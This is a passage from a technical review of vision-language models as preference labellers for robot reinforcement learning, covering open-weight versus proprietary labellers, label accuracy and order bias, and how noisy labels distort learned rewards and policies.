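| Close door | 95.7% | 73.0% |
| Open window | 69.2% | 5.3% |
| Average | 65.1% | 51.4% |

The open-weight model's labels were clearly good enough to train on, since they led to success rates above two-thirds on four of the six tasks. The results don't show that they were better than the script's labels, because the two methods choose their pairs differently and the window task accounts for most of the gap in the averages.

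The wording of the prompt also mattered. Wu and colleagues found that, with RL-VLM-F's original prompt, the model often favoured whichever item came second and attributed details of one image to the other. They rewrote the prompt so that the model examined each item separately before comparing them, and told it to abstain when the evidence was weak. With the new prompt, five open-weight models with 8 to 78 billion parameters were right on 92.3% of the pairs they answered, though they abstained often. The images came from recorded demonstrations. Some of the apparent need for a strong proprietary model may therefore come from using a prompt that suits strong models.

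Smaller models can still be too weak. Müller and Kudenko call large vision-language models too expensive to query repeatedly, and used Ovis2, with 16 billion parameters, and Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion, each of which fits on a single GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory. On two of the four Meta-World tasks, Ovis2's labels were no better than chance. Müller and Kudenko could accept this because their method uses the labels only to speed up learning of a task that already has a reward, whereas RL-VLM-F learns from the labels alone.

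Open-weight models have produced useful labels for both images and text, so a proprietary model is not required. It is less clear whether they match the best proprietary models. None of these experiments gave an open-weight and a proprietary model the same prompt and the same pairs of robot images, then trained policies on both sets of labels.

### A small model trained only to compare

Another way to avoid proprietary models is to train a labeller for the job. In *VLP* (2025), Liu, Bai and colleagues trained a model that scores how well a video follows a written instruction. To label a pair of videos, the program scores both and labels the one with the higher score as preferred.

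Training such a model takes preference labels, and the clever part of the method is that nobody has to provide them. Meta-World comes with a scripted controller for each of its 50 tasks. Liu and colleagues used these controllers to record three kinds of attempt:

- expert attempts, in which the controller completes the task with a little random noise;
- medium attempts, which stop after half of the stages, for instance when the arm has reached the drawer handle but not pulled it;
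- random attempts, in which the arm moves without purpose.

They recorded 32 videos of each kind for every task, 4,800 in all, and set aside five tasks for testing. Because they knew how they had made each video, they knew which one in a pair was better.

A model trained only on comparisons between attempts at the same task could learn to recognise skill while ignoring the instruction. They therefore added two other kinds of pair. In the first, both videos show the same task but the instruction is for a different one, and the correct answer is a tie. In the second, the videos show different tasks, and the one that matches the instruction is preferred even if it shows a random attempt and the other shows an expert. Without the second kind, the model's accuracy at matching videos to instructions fell from 91.7% to 63.0%.

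The model builds on CLIP, a network that relates images to text, and uses eight frames from each video. Training took about six hours on one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. GPT-4V wrote varied instructions, but it wasn't essential. Accuracy was 97.0% with instructions from the open-weight Llama-3.1-8B and 97.4% with GPT-4V's.

Those figures are for five tasks left out of the model's training, on which its labels agreed with a scripted teacher's for 93% to 100% of pairs. The average was 97.0% with a different choice of test tasks. Liu and colleagues also trained a version on eight tasks from another simulator, ManiSkill2, and it scored 97.9% on three new ones. Halving the Meta-World training data lowered accuracy only to 94.2%.

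The labels were also good enough to train policies. Liu and colleagues used 100 labels per task to test three algorithms that learn from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. All three had a higher average success rate with VLP's labels than with the script's, and the most successful averaged 83.8% compared with 78.0%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the true reward on some tasks is an imperfect measure of the goal, as Wang and colleagues did for Sweep Into.

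The accuracy is impressive for such a small model, but the test was fairly easy. Liu and colleagues divided each task's recordings into two groups by similarity and paired clips from one group with clips from the other. This makes near-identical pairs less likely, but a policy produces many such pairs once it has nearly learned a task. The test tasks were also similar to the training tasks. They included closing a drawer and closing a door, while the training tasks included opening them, with the same arm in the same simulator.

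A laboratory with a different robot would have to record new attempts and would need controllers that can already do dozens of related tasks. That is a large investment for one task, but it makes more sense for a laboratory that expects to train many policies on the same robot, since each label then costs almost nothing. Liu and colleagues also warn that the model is more likely to be wrong when an instruction leaves out part of the goal, or when video and words cannot fully express the task, as with complicated assembly.

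### Quotas, changing models and terms of use

Depending on a proprietary model has drawbacks besides price, and the quota on GPT-4V is the clearest example. It limited the labels for cloth folding and prevented Wang and colleagues from testing GPT-4V on the other six tasks, so their results don't show whether the stronger model would have helped there too.

Experiments that use proprietary models are also harder to repeat. Wang and colleagues identify their labellers only as Gemini-Pro and GPT-4V, and a company can change the model it offers under such a name. Dong and colleagues give a dated version, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, which helps only as long as OpenAI keeps it available. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running the same version.

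Publishing the labels only partly solves this problem. It works for Motif, because others can train new policies on the same 500,000 answers. In RL-VLM-F, the pairs come from the agent's own behaviour during training. A new run produces different behaviour and needs new labels, so without the original model the experiment can't be repeated exactly. When Wu and colleagues compared their method with RL-VLM-F, they used InternVL3-78B for both, which made the comparison fair but did not check the results Wang and colleagues had obtained with Gemini-Pro.

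Using labels from proprietary models also raises the question of permission. AI companies have become more protective of their models' outputs because competitors can use them for distillation, training one model to imitate another. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports that Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and that hiding a model's reasoning has made distillation more difficult.

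A reward model trained on GPT's preferences also imitates GPT, though narrowly. Whether this is allowed depends on the wording of the provider's terms. A ban on building competing products would probably not cover a reward model for a robot that opens drawers, but a ban on training any model on the outputs would. Selling a general-purpose labeller trained on a proprietary model's answers would be riskier under either ban.

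Open-weight models have their own licences, and their training data may not be public. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open-weight releases and found that none supplied the training-data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. Researchers who use one of these models as a labeller therefore can't easily check whether it was trained on images from their test tasks.

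### How far behind are open-weight models now?

On general benchmarks, the best open-weight models are a few months behind proprietary ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days they took to match scores that proprietary models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average delay since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of task that a model can complete.

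An open-weight model can be only a few months behind proprietary models and still be much less capable. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. An open-weight model can be both 93 days and 18 points behind if proprietary models have improved sharply in the last three months. Tom's Hardware reports that export controls and the measures against distillation could widen the delay to an estimated nine months.

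The models with the shortest delays are also too large for most robotics laboratories to run. The earlier Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends at least 64 accelerator chips to run it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026). In September, the best open-weight model that fitted on one server was 10 points below the leading proprietary model on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fitted on one GPU was 23 points below. The 23-point gap is the relevant one for a laboratory like Müller and Kudenko's, which labels with a single GPU.

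A laboratory can also pay another company to run a large open-weight model. Mozilla found one that cost 30% of Claude Fable 5's list price and scored two points lower. The laboratory again has a bill and a quota, but if the company stops offering the model, another company can run the same weights.

An open-weight model doesn't have to match the latest proprietary one to replace the labellers in the original experiments. RL-VLM-F, which appeared in 2024, worked on six tasks with the version of Gemini-Pro available at the time. If open-weight models now trail proprietary ones by three to nine months, the best of them passed that version's level of general ability long ago.

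General ability is only a rough guide to labelling, though. None of these indices measures whether a model can tell from two pictures of a robot arm which drawer is a centimetre further open. Ovis2 could describe both images and answer in the required format, but on the drawer task it chose the second image in more than 93% of comparisons, although Müller and Kudenko showed it every pair in both orders.

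## How accurate are the labels, and where do the errors fall?

Ovis2's labels for the drawer task were right 47.7% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing. On the same task, Wu and colleagues found that five other open-weight models were right on 91.3% of the pairs they answered when the two images were 11 to 20 video frames apart. Differences between the models probably explain only part of this gap, because accuracy also depends on which pairs the experimenters chose, how they worded the question and how they handled abstentions.

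### Counting the "unsure" answers

To measure accuracy, experimenters compare each label with a true label, which they usually compute from the environment's reward or from a measure of progress, such as how far the drawer is open. A teacher that always answers has a single accuracy, the share of its labels that are correct. If the teacher can abstain, there are C correct labels, W wrong ones and U abstentions. Wu and colleagues and Müller and Kudenko both leave out the abstentions:

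$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C}{C+W}$$

Letting a model abstain can raise its measured accuracy without making it any better at judging images. Suppose a model compares 100 pairs of images, of which 60 are easy and 40 are hard. It gets 57 of the easy pairs right and guesses on the hard ones, getting 20 right, so its accuracy is 77%. If a new prompt lets it abstain and it skips 30 of the hard pairs, it might still get 57 easy pairs right, along with 5 of the 10 remaining hard pairs. Its accuracy is then 62 out of 70, or 89%. If abstentions counted as failures, the same answers would score 62%.

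The 89% is the relevant figure for training because RL-VLM-F and similar systems discard the abstentions. Discarding them seems right, since *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) found that policies trained directly on a vision-language model's labels did better without the "equal" ones. But the laboratory still pays for 100 comparisons to get 70 labels, and the reward model learns little about the hard pairs.

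### Pairs that look alike

Wang and colleagues expected a vision-language model, like a person, to have trouble comparing two nearly identical images. To test this, they sorted image pairs into ten groups by the true difference in progress, such as how much further open one drawer was than the other. They counted the correct labels, wrong labels and abstentions in each group.

As the difference grew, the share of correct labels generally rose and the shares of wrong labels and abstentions fell. The trend was clearest for balancing the pole, opening the drawer and pushing the ball. On every task, correct labels outnumbered wrong ones overall.

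Wu and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 on their five open-weight models. For each of four Meta-World tasks, they took pairs of frames from one demonstration and varied the number of frames between them. The prompt encouraged the models to be conservative, so they abstained often. The table averages the results over the models and tasks. Its last column shows the number of wrong labels per 100 pairs submitted, calculated from the published rates for each task.

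| Frames apart | Abstained | Accuracy when answering | Wrong labels per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% | About 10 |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% | About 5 |
| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% | About 1 |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% | Fewer than 1 |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% | Fewer than 1 |

Almost all the errors fall on pairs whose two frames are close together in time. The models abstained most often on those pairs, but abstaining was a poor filter. At gaps of one to five frames, they abstained on three-quarters of the pairs and did only somewhat better than guessing on the rest. At gaps of 11 to 20 frames, they still abstained on two-thirds of the pairs, even though they were nearly always right when they answered. A less cautious prompt might have produced many more good labels at these longer gaps, unless the models would have mislabeled the pairs they skipped.

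The overall accuracy of 92.3% that Wu and colleagues report depends heavily on the mix of gaps between frames in their test. It would have been 61.5% if the test had used only the closest frames. The figures for the longest gaps cover only two of the four tasks, drawer opening and button pressing.

Taking both frames from one demonstration also makes the comparison easier. The object starts in the same place in both images and the robot is making steady progress, so the later frame is nearly always better. A policy in training also produces failed attempts, in which the arm may push the drawer shut again or miss the handle. Frames from two such attempts can differ in many ways unrelated to progress.

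### Order bias

Müller and Kudenko used a more varied set of pairs. They collected 100 images per task from two to four attempts by expert policies, and asked a vision-language model to compare every pair of images in both orders. They also had it compare each image with itself, which brought the total to 10,000 comparisons per task. Ovis2 labelled the four Meta-World tasks, and Qwen3-VL labelled three tasks in Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen full of other objects.

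| Task | Model | Chose first image | Chose second image | No preference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press button | Ovis2 | 1,906 | 8,094 | 0 | 59.4% |
| Open window | Ovis2 | 639 | 9,361 | 0 | 54.7% |
| Open drawer | Ovis2 | 567 | 9,335 | 98 | 47.7% |
| Open door | Ovis2 | 1,117 | 8,857 | 26 | 48.5% |
| Open microwave | Qwen3-VL | 5,436 | 3,951 | 613 | 75.3% |
| Turn on burner | Qwen3-VL | 5,356 | 4,081 | 563 | 70.2% |
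| Flip light switch | Qwen3-VL | 3,703 | 5,590 | 707 | 60.4% |

Every image appeared equally often in each position, so a model without order bias would choose the second image about half the time. Ovis2 chose it in more than 80% of comparisons on each of the four tasks. Qwen3-VL had a much smaller bias, towards the first image on two tasks and towards the second on the light switch task.

A program that always chose the second image would score 49.5% on this test. Of the 10,000 comparisons, neither image is better in 100, and the second image is better in half of the other 9,900. Ovis2 scored below this baseline on the drawer and door tasks.

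The counts also limit how often Ovis2 can have preferred the same image in both orders, because doing so means choosing the first image in one order and the second in the other. On the window task it chose the first image only 639 times, so it was consistent on at most 639 of the 4,950 pairs of different images and contradicted itself on at least 87%. A pair on which it contradicted itself gives one correct answer out of two, so contradicting itself on every pair would give 4,950 correct answers. Each consistent judgement adds one to that total if it is right and subtracts one if it is wrong. Ovis2 gave about 5,470 correct answers, so at least 90% of its consistent judgements must have been right, and it could apparently judge some of the window images quite well.

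The result is worse for the drawer, where by the same reasoning a score below 49.5% means the consistent judgements were wrong more often than right. RL-SaLLM-F presents each pair in both orders and keeps only the answers that agree. Here that check would have produced a small set of good labels for the window and a small set of mostly bad ones for the drawer.

Other models have the same problem. Chen and colleagues tested eight vision-language models on ten tasks, with 100 pairs per task and the correct answers split evenly between the two sides. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored exactly 50% on seven tasks, and DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny did so on five, most likely because they gave the same answer for every pair in those tasks.

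The favoured position varies. In *How well can LLMs provide planning feedback in grounded environments?*, Li and Zhong (2025) found that the 8-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3.1 strongly favoured the first option in a test with text. The 70-billion-parameter version was much less affected.

This fault can look like accuracy if a test doesn't vary the order of the images. Ovis2 would have scored about 94% on the window test if the better image had come second in every pair.

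### Why the results differ so much

Both studies tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, so worse models alone don't explain the lower accuracy in Müller and Kudenko's study. Qwen3-VL was one of the five models that averaged 92.3% in Wu and colleagues' study, but it scored between 60% and 75% on Müller and Kudenko's kitchen images. Those images are more cluttered, so the two results don't conflict, but they show how much the same model's accuracy can depend on the test.

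The choice of pairs is part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues drew each pair from a single demonstration, while Müller and Kudenko mixed images from several attempts, and in Meta-World the object starts each attempt in a different position. Very similar frames can't account for Ovis2's low scores, because only 470 of its 4,950 pairs on each task came from the same attempt and were five or fewer frames apart.

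The prompt probably matters too. Müller and Kudenko used a single prompt adapted from RL-VLM-F, which asks the model to describe both images, compare them and give a label in one reply. Wu and colleagues also saw a bias towards the second image until they rewrote RL-VLM-F's prompt, so some of Ovis2's apparent weakness may come from the prompt.

The Meta-World question also did not match the rule behind the true labels. Müller and Kudenko ranked images by the distance between the object and its goal. If the object was in the same place in both, as it is before the robot touches it, they used the distance between the gripper and the object. They explained this rule in the kitchen prompt, but in the Meta-World prompt they asked only in which image "the goal is better achieved". If the drawer is shut in both images, a reasonable answer is that there is no difference, but any choice Ovis2 made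 on such a pair counted as right or wrong according to the position of the gripper. Qwen3-VL's higher scores could be partly due to the fuller instructions in the kitchen prompt.

Different abstention rates widen the gap further. Ovis2 abstained on fewer than 1% of comparisons, so nearly all its guesses counted towards its accuracy. The models in the other study abstained on more than two-thirds of pairs 20 or fewer frames apart.

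The test by Chen and colleagues compares the models more cleanly, because each one labelled the same tasks. The proprietary Gemini-2.0-Flash was the most accurate overall, averaging 82% and ranging from 70% to 91% on individual tasks. GPT-4.1-nano, a small proprietary model from OpenAI, averaged 68%. Phi-3.5-Vision, a small open-weight model, averaged 67%, but on two of the Minecraft tasks it reached 90% and beat Gemini by at least 10 percentage points.

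With only 100 pairs per task, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points. The averages are more reliable and support the complaint that good labels need a strong model. They are weaker evidence on whether that model must be proprietary, because the test included only small open-weight models.

Gemini's average corresponds to a noise rate of about 18%. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* reports that 20% to 30% of the labels in its own data are wrong. It is therefore reasonable to expect about one wrong label in five from a labeller whose labels are good enough to train on, unless the pairs are especially easy. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of those in these tests and may do better.

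Accuracy can also fall far below 50%. The caption-matching model CLIP picked the correct drawer image in only 7 of 100 pairs. Random guessing would almost never do so badly, so CLIP must have given higher scores to the images further from the goal. Reversing all the labels would have made them 93% accurate, but a reward model trained on the original labels would learn to give higher rewards when the drawer is shut.

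### Comparing actions

The tests described so far compare situations the agent has reached. Li and Zhong had models compare two actions the agent could take next, only one of which was the best available. They used six tasks, including simple grid games, a text game about household chores and a simulated robot arm lifting an object. They determined the true label from the best policy for each task, or a close approximation of it.

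Four open-weight language models read descriptions of the situation. Two were versions of Llama 3.1, and two were reasoning models, QwQ and DeepSeek R1, which write out their working at length before they answer. In Cliff Walking, a game about reaching a goal without falling off a cliff, accuracy rose from 33% for the smaller Llama to 100% for R1. In HierarchyCraft, a game about gathering materials and making tools, it rose from 51% to 89%. QwQ, with 32 billion parameters, is less than half the size of the larger Llama but was more accurate on four of the six tasks.

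Neither model size nor reasoning improved accuracy much on the robot arm. The four models scored 55% to 67% when they compared its movements from numbers in the text, similar to the 58% to 72% that Tu and colleagues measured for GPT-4o-mini on written robot trajectories. Four vision-language models that saw a picture of the arm instead scored higher, at 70% to 82%.

Pictures gave worse results than text in Door Key, a grid game in which the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door. Models given a map made of text characters scored 66% to 98%, and models given a screenshot scored 39% to 61%. The text map gives the exact position of every wall, while the weaker vision-language models often misread the walls or the agent's direction. The text for the arm also gives exact positions, but the model has to predict the effect of each movement.

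On the robot arm, adding the history of earlier steps to the prompt raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini from 70% to 76% but lowered that of the smallest vision-language model from 82% to 54%.

Li and Zhong also read the wrong answers and found four main causes:

- Some replies were invalid, such as "BOTH" when the model had to choose one action. These came mostly from small models and counted as wrong, which is one way to score below 50%.
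- Some models lacked knowledge of the task and reasoned correctly from a false assumption about the game.
- Some knew the rules but applied them wrongly. On the robot arm, a model could state the formula for the gripper's next position and then miscalculate it.
- Vision-language models sometimes misread the picture.

A larger model or a better prompt might fix any of these errors. Telling the models more about how a game worked reduced the errors caused by missing knowledge. It helped the larger models most, and in the complicated crafting game the long description made the smallest model slightly worse.

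### What the picture leaves out

Some errors would remain even if the model read every image perfectly. A flat image loses depth, so a drawer that slides straight towards the camera may look almost the same after moving several centimetres. The robot's arm can also cover the handle. The simulator, however, computes the true label from the exact positions. Müller and Kudenko point out that matching the true label may sometimes be impossible with a single fixed camera.

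More images could supply the missing information, but they could also introduce errors. Wu and colleagues saw a model mix up details between two images when given RL-VLM-F's prompt. This could produce a wrong label even when both images are clear and the model interprets the task correctly. Chen and colleagues compare single images instead of clips partly because they consider models less reliable with several images or video in complex scenes.

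### When the true label is a choice

Müller and Kudenko also describe a pair whose correct label is debatable. In one image, the door is closer to the goal, but the robot has lost its grip on the handle. In the other, the door has moved less, but the robot has a firm grip. Their rule labels the image with more progress as better. Someone could reasonably prefer the other image if they thought the robot needed its grip to finish the job, but a model with that preference would be marked wrong on every pair of this kind.

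Many goals have competing parts like this. RL-VLM-F's instruction for moving the glass is to get it as close as possible to a red circle without "too many water droplets" spilling. It doesn't specify how many drops are too many, or how much closer the glass must be to make up for spilling a few more. The environment's reward defines this trade-off exactly, but the model isn't given that reward. In the ring task, where the agent must keep moving clockwise, neither of two separate positions is truly better than the other.

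R1 made a similar mistake in Cliff Walking, where it sometimes rejected the best move on the grounds that the agent should stay well away from the edge. Li and Zhong counted this as an error because the game rewards only the shortest safe route, but the same preference would be sensible for a real robot near a cliff.

The wording of the question can create disagreements too. When Li and Zhong asked whether a single action was "good or bad", models gave a "good" label to many actions that were helpful but not the best available. Asking whether it was the best action greatly reduced those errors. A noise rate therefore measures disagreement with one definition of success, and some of that disagreement arises because the instructions don't state that definition.

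Ambiguous pairs may do more damage than plainly wrong labels. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that replacing RL-VLM-F's usual loss with one less sensitive to wrong labels improved performance only slightly, and takes this as a sign that ambiguous comparisons were the larger problem. The evidence is indirect, because such a loss may not help if the errors follow a pattern. Müller and Kudenko saw no benefit from the same change, and they suspect this was because Ovis2 tended to choose the second image.

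## How does a wrong label change the reward and then the policy?

A wrong label does the most damage where the reward model already had the right answer. In the example of two clips whose rewards added up to 3 and 1, the gap is 2, and a wrong label pushes on it about seven times as hard as a right one. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) point out in *Similarity as Reward Alignment* that this ratio grows quickly with the gap. At a gap of 3, it is about 20.

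The reward model still gives the better option in a pair a higher reward as long as right labels outnumber wrong ones. If the answer to a pair is obvious and 20% of its labels are wrong, the effects of the right and wrong labels cancel out when the model gives the better option a probability of 0.8, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.39. Training moves the gap toward that value however large the true gap is.

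### Errors that strike every pair equally

Suppose every label has the same probability e of being the opposite of what the teacher meant, and let P be the probability that the teacher means to prefer A. The recorded label favours A if the teacher means A and the label is intact, or if the teacher means B and the label flips:

$$P' = (1-e)P + e(1-P) = (1-2e)P + e$$

If P is 0.9 and e is 0.2, then P′ is 0.74. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a probability of 0.9 means a reward gap of 2.20, and 0.74 means a gap of only 1.05. The order survives, because

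$$P' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

and the right-hand side keeps its sign as long as fewer than half the labels flip.

Flipped labels don't shrink all the reward gaps by the same factor. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) note in *Provably Robust DPO*, a study of this kind of noise in language-model training, that flips distort the log-odds, which are the reward gaps in the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the teacher prefers A to B with probability 0.9 and B to C with probability 0.9. Each gap is 2.20, so A should be 4.39 above C. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the two smaller gaps shrink to 1.05 each and add up to 2.09, but the labels that compare A directly with C imply a gap of 1.34. No set of rewards fits all three gaps, so the reward model can only approximate them.

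Wrong labels can change the policy even when the learned rewards rank situations correctly, because reinforcement learning adds rewards up. Suppose the true reward for a step in situation A is 5 higher than for a step in C, and the reward for a step in B is 1 higher than in C. Relative to four steps in C, one step in A and three in C then earn 5 more, while four steps in B earn only 4 more. If 20% of labels are flipped and each pair of situations is compared equally often, the best-fitting rewards put A 1.57 above C and B 0.43 above C. Four steps in B now earn about 1.7 more than four in C, which exceeds 1.57, so the agent chooses B.

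### The price in labels

Random errors also make each label less informative. If a teacher prefers A to B 55% of the time, it takes about 400 labels to distinguish this from no preference by a margin of two standard errors. Flipping 20% of the labels at random lowers the 55% to 53%, and the same test then takes about 1,100 labels.

In general, near a tie, each label carries (1 − 2e)² times as much information as a clean one. The number of labels needed rises by the inverse:

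| Noise rate | Labels needed, compared with no errors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45.8% | About 140 times |

Chowdhury and colleagues proved a guarantee of the same form for their noise-corrected method. The error bound grows with 1/(1 − 2e) and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so keeping the error constant takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as without flips. The size of the gap is even harder to estimate for clear pairs, and at a true probability of 0.9, 20% flips raise the number of labels needed about sixfold.

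The last row of the table shows the noise rate that Li and colleagues measured for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on CartPole. The agent still learned from the model's labels because most of the errors were on similar images. Uniform errors at the same rate would have made the labels almost useless.

### A damaged reward can still produce a good policy

Rajaram and colleagues measured the reward and the policy separately. They took human preference labels for recordings of simulated robots, flipped some at random, and fitted a Preference Transformer, an existing reward model based on the Bradley-Terry formula. A policy then trained on the recordings without acting in the environment. These are the results for a two-legged walker whose recordings include expert behaviour:

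| Labels flipped | Correlation of learned and true reward | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 109.7 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 109.9 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 109.4 |
| 40% | −0.14 | 93.7 |

When 20% of the labels were flipped, the learned reward had almost no relation to the true one, yet the policy performed as well as it did with no flips. This is probably because the training algorithm keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, much of which was already expert. On recordings of a one-legged hopper from an agent that was still learning, the score was 74.5 with no flips, 86.3 at 10% and 49.8 at 20%, but results varied widely between runs. Even the labels counted as 0% flipped contain whatever mistakes the human labellers made.

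An agent that gathers its own experience has no expert recordings to fall back on, so it depends more on the reward.

### Errors that depend on the pair

For feature-dependent noise, Li and colleagues replace the constant e with a function N(A, B), the probability of a flip for that particular pair. The formula otherwise stays the same:

$$P' = \big(1-2N(A,B)\big)\,P + N(A,B)$$

If N is above one half for some kind of pair, 1 − 2N is negative and the preference reverses for those pairs. More labels then make the reward model more likely to learn the wrong order. If N is exactly one half, the labels for those pairs contain no information about the correct order.

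*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves that a program trained on noisy labels to sort items into two classes still learns the right classes if the flip rate N is below one half for every item, even if N varies from item to item. This requires enough data and a flexible enough model. The paper's bound on the remaining error grows with 1/(1 − 2N) for the item with the highest N, so a few items whose labels are flipped almost half the time can make learning very slow.

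Without such a condition, there is no guarantee. Im and Grigas (2023) proved in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that, in the worst case, learning from noisy labels leaves an error proportional to the average noise rate, unless the learner also has some clean labels or can make strong assumptions about the data.

The reassuring result doesn't fully carry over to reward models, because it needs a model that can answer every pair separately, and a reward model has to give each image one number. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, but the robot's arm covers part of the scene in A. The teacher is right 55% of the time on the two pairs that include A and 95% of the time on B against C. A then wins 55% of its comparisons, and B wins an average of 70% (45% against A and 95% against C). With equal numbers of each comparison, the Bradley-Terry model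 ranks items by how often they win, so it puts B above A even though the teacher is right more often than wrong on every pair.

### Three teachers with the same accuracy

In a simulated soccer task that Li and colleagues used, a robot arm has to move a ball into a goal, which sometimes hides most of the ball from the camera. Three hypothetical teachers compare pairs of images from a task like this, and each is wrong on 20% of the pairs.

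A careless teacher makes mistakes at random, which shrinks the differences in the learned reward, but the reward still rises as the ball gets closer to the goal. The policy learns to score with about three times as many labels as it would need from a perfect teacher.

A short-sighted teacher is always right when the ball is clearly closer to the goal in one image. On the 40% of pairs where the distances are almost equal, it guesses, and half the guesses are wrong. The guesses average out to no preference, and each wrong one does little harm. If the ball is 30 centimetres from the goal in one image and 31 in the other, the wrong choice is only a centimetre worse. The policy probably learns faster than from the careless teacher, because every clear comparison is labelled correctly. But if a ball on the goal line and a ball just over it look the same to the short-sighted teacher, the reward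 may be equally high for both, and the policy may stop with the ball on the line, without scoring.

The last teacher treats any ball it can't see as having gone in, but sometimes the ball has missed and rolled behind the goal, where the frame hides it and the arm can't reach it. In 20% of the pairs, one image shows a ball hidden this way, and the teacher always prefers that image. It labels all other pairs correctly. The reward rises as the ball approaches the goal and is highest when the ball disappears behind it, so the policy learns to miss. Using a million labels instead of a thousand would make the reward model more confident but produce the same policy.

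### How the policy changes the next labels

The 20% applies to the pairs at the start of training, and the pairs change as the policy learns. When the reward model overrates a situation, the policy learns to reach it more often, so it appears in more of the pairs the teacher labels next.

With the careless teacher, labeling new pairs from the policy's own behavior corrects mistakes. If a few wrong labels make a poor position look good, the policy visits it more often, the teacher sees it in many more pairs, and four out of five new labels lower its reward. An underrated position is harder to correct because the policy avoids it, so it seldom appears in new pairs.

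With the blind spot, the new labels reinforce the mistake. At the start, the ball is hidden in about 11% of images, so 20% of random pairs have one image with the ball hidden and one with it visible. The teacher mislabels all of these pairs, so a test before training would put its accuracy at 80%. Once the ball is hidden in half of the images, half of the pairs are of this kind, and in another quarter the ball is hidden in both images. If the teacher abstains on that quarter, two-thirds of its labels are wrong.

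The short-sighted teacher's noise rate also rises late in training because attempts look more alike, as they did to the human teachers in Metcalf and colleagues' study. If the teacher keeps guessing, the rate approaches 50%, which mostly stops the policy from improving further.

The way an algorithm picks pairs can speed this up. Lee and colleagues found that picking the pairs on which the reward model is least certain led to better policies for Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot, although more of those pairs were ties. Their teacher marked the ties as ties, but a teacher that guessed would give many of them wrong labels.

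Policies can also go wrong when no new labels are collected, as the endless Pong rallies of Christiano and colleagues showed. *LEMUR* reports another example, from a one-legged robot with two competing goals. The MORAL method inferred its rewards from expert demonstrations and never updated them. Its policy's returns peaked in the middle of training and then steadily declined, while LEMUR, which kept collecting labels, did better. The two methods differ in other ways too, but such a decline would be expected when a policy moves into situations its fixed reward never covered.

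### Tests with deliberately wrong labels

In B-Pref (2021), Lee and colleagues found that randomly flipping 10% of a scripted teacher's answers often produced poor policies on two walking and two manipulation tasks. Another scripted teacher drew each answer from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it made most of its mistakes when the true returns were close. This simple form of feature-dependent noise often did harm too. The two teachers' noise rates were not matched, so the results don't show which kind of error is worse.

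Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which replaces the 1 and 0 in the loss with 0.95 and 0.05 so that no label counts as certain. It barely helped. Smoothing limits the reward model's confidence, but it treats right and wrong labels alike.

The damage from 10% errors depends on the task. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that with 10% of labels flipped, PEBBLE's score on Walker fell from 877 with a perfect teacher to 749, while its success rate at pressing a button fell only from 100% to 93%. With 30% flipped, the Walker score was 431 and the button-pressing success rate was 22%. More recently, *LEMUR* reports reasonable performance on a simulated running robot with up to 15% of labels flipped.

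### Filtering out suspicious labels

RIME extends PEBBLE by trying to find wrong labels and remove or reverse them. It relies on neural networks tending to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. If most labels are right, the reward model should soon predict the right answers, and the wrong labels should be the ones to which it assigns a low probability.

1. During PEBBLE's early exploration phase, the reward model learns to predict the bonus the agent gets for reaching unfamiliar situations. This "warm start" means that it doesn't begin with random judgements when the first labels arrive.
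2. For each label, the program calculates how far the label is from the reward model's prediction. For a definite preference this distance is the same as the usual loss.
3. The program sets a lower threshold from the largest loss among the labels it trusted in the last update. If that was 0.13, the model gave every trusted answer a probability of at least 0.88. A wrong label on a similarly clear pair should then have a loss of at least 2.13. The program adds an allowance for unfamiliar behaviour, which gets smaller as training goes on.
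4. It keeps the labels below the lower threshold.
5. It flips the labels above an upper threshold of about 6.9, which are answers to which the model gave a probability below one in a thousand.
6. It leaves out those in between and trains the reward model on the rest. It repeats the check at every training step, so a label it leaves out now can return later.

The table compares the two methods with a perfect teacher and with one that flips 30% of its answers. It shows scores out of 1,000 for Walker and Quadruped, and success rates for the other two tasks.

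| Task | PEBBLE, no errors | PEBBLE, 30% errors | RIME, no errors | RIME, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 877 | 431 | 959 | 741 |
| Quadruped | 620 | 125 | 678 | 301 |
| Press button | 100% | 22% | 100% | 80% |
| Hammer a nail | 37% | 9% | 56% | 59% |

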